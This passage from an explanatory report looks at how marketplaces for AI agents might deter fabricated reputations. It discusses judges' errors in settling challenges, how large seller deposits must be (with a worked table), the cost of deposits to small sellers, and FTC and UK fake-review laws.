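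In the experiment, a judge that always knew the product's true quality settled every challenge. The working paper proposes a jury of other users for real markets, but the experiment didn't test one. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to deposits partly because someone has to decide when to confiscate a deposit, and many internet users distrust central authorities.

Judges' mistakes can let dishonest buyers profit. In the simulation by Lei and colleagues, a challenge cost $1 and a successful one brought the buyer $8. If judges wrongly upheld more than one in eight complaints about good work, a buyer could make money on average by challenging everything. A higher fee would discourage this, but also deter honest complaints. Judges may also have a stake in the outcome. If a marketplace added deposits to ERC-8183 jobs, for instance, a client who was also the evaluator could reject good work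 and collect the deposit.

Mistakes also increase the deposit needed to deter fabrication. If the marketplace wrongly punishes a share e of honest sellers, honesty no longer fully protects the deposit. Leaving aside other losses, the deposit then has to exceed

D > G / (p − e).

The table shows the deposit needed to deter a $200 gain if the marketplace wrongly punishes 2% of honest sellers:

| Fabricators caught | Deposit needed | Honest seller's expected loss |
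|---|---|---|
| 80% | $256 | $5 |
| 20% | $1,111 | $22 |
| 5% | $6,667 | $133 |

A marketplace that is bad at finding fabricators would therefore need deposits large enough to seriously harm honest sellers. If cheating is also rare, most of the sellers it punishes may be honest, as in the earlier example where only 29% of flags were correct. A shared funding source might justify investigating a seller, but it is poor grounds for taking $1,000. The marketplace could demand stronger evidence and hear appeals, but it would then also catch fewer fabricators.

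Deposits are hardest on small sellers. The $950 deposit in the first example equals the revenue from almost 48 translations. If the owner could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money, locking it up would cost $95 a year, or the revenue from nearly five translations. A large company would hardly notice the same deposit. Friedman and Resnick identified the same problem with entry fees.

A deposit for each open job would be easier to afford. With a slashed share of 0.35, the translator would deposit $7 for a $20 job and get it back afterwards. That may discourage the translator from cheating on the job, but it wouldn't deter an owner who expects a fabricated record to bring in $200. Yang and colleagues' complaint-based penalty requires no capital because it lowers a seller's reputation instead of taking money. However, it deters only sellers who would find that reputation costly to replace.

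### Legal penalties for the owner

A person or company can be liable for faking an agent's reviews even after abandoning the agent's identity. Since October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials (16 CFR Part 465) has forbidden businesses, including individual sellers, to create or sell reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the service. Courts can impose civil penalties on those who knowingly break it. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

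These laws protect consumers, so it is less clear how they apply to ratings that only other companies' agents read. Authorities also have to find out who controls the wallets, and those people may be in another country. If one faker in a thousand were fined $50,000, the fine would add only $50 to the expected cost of faking a reputation.
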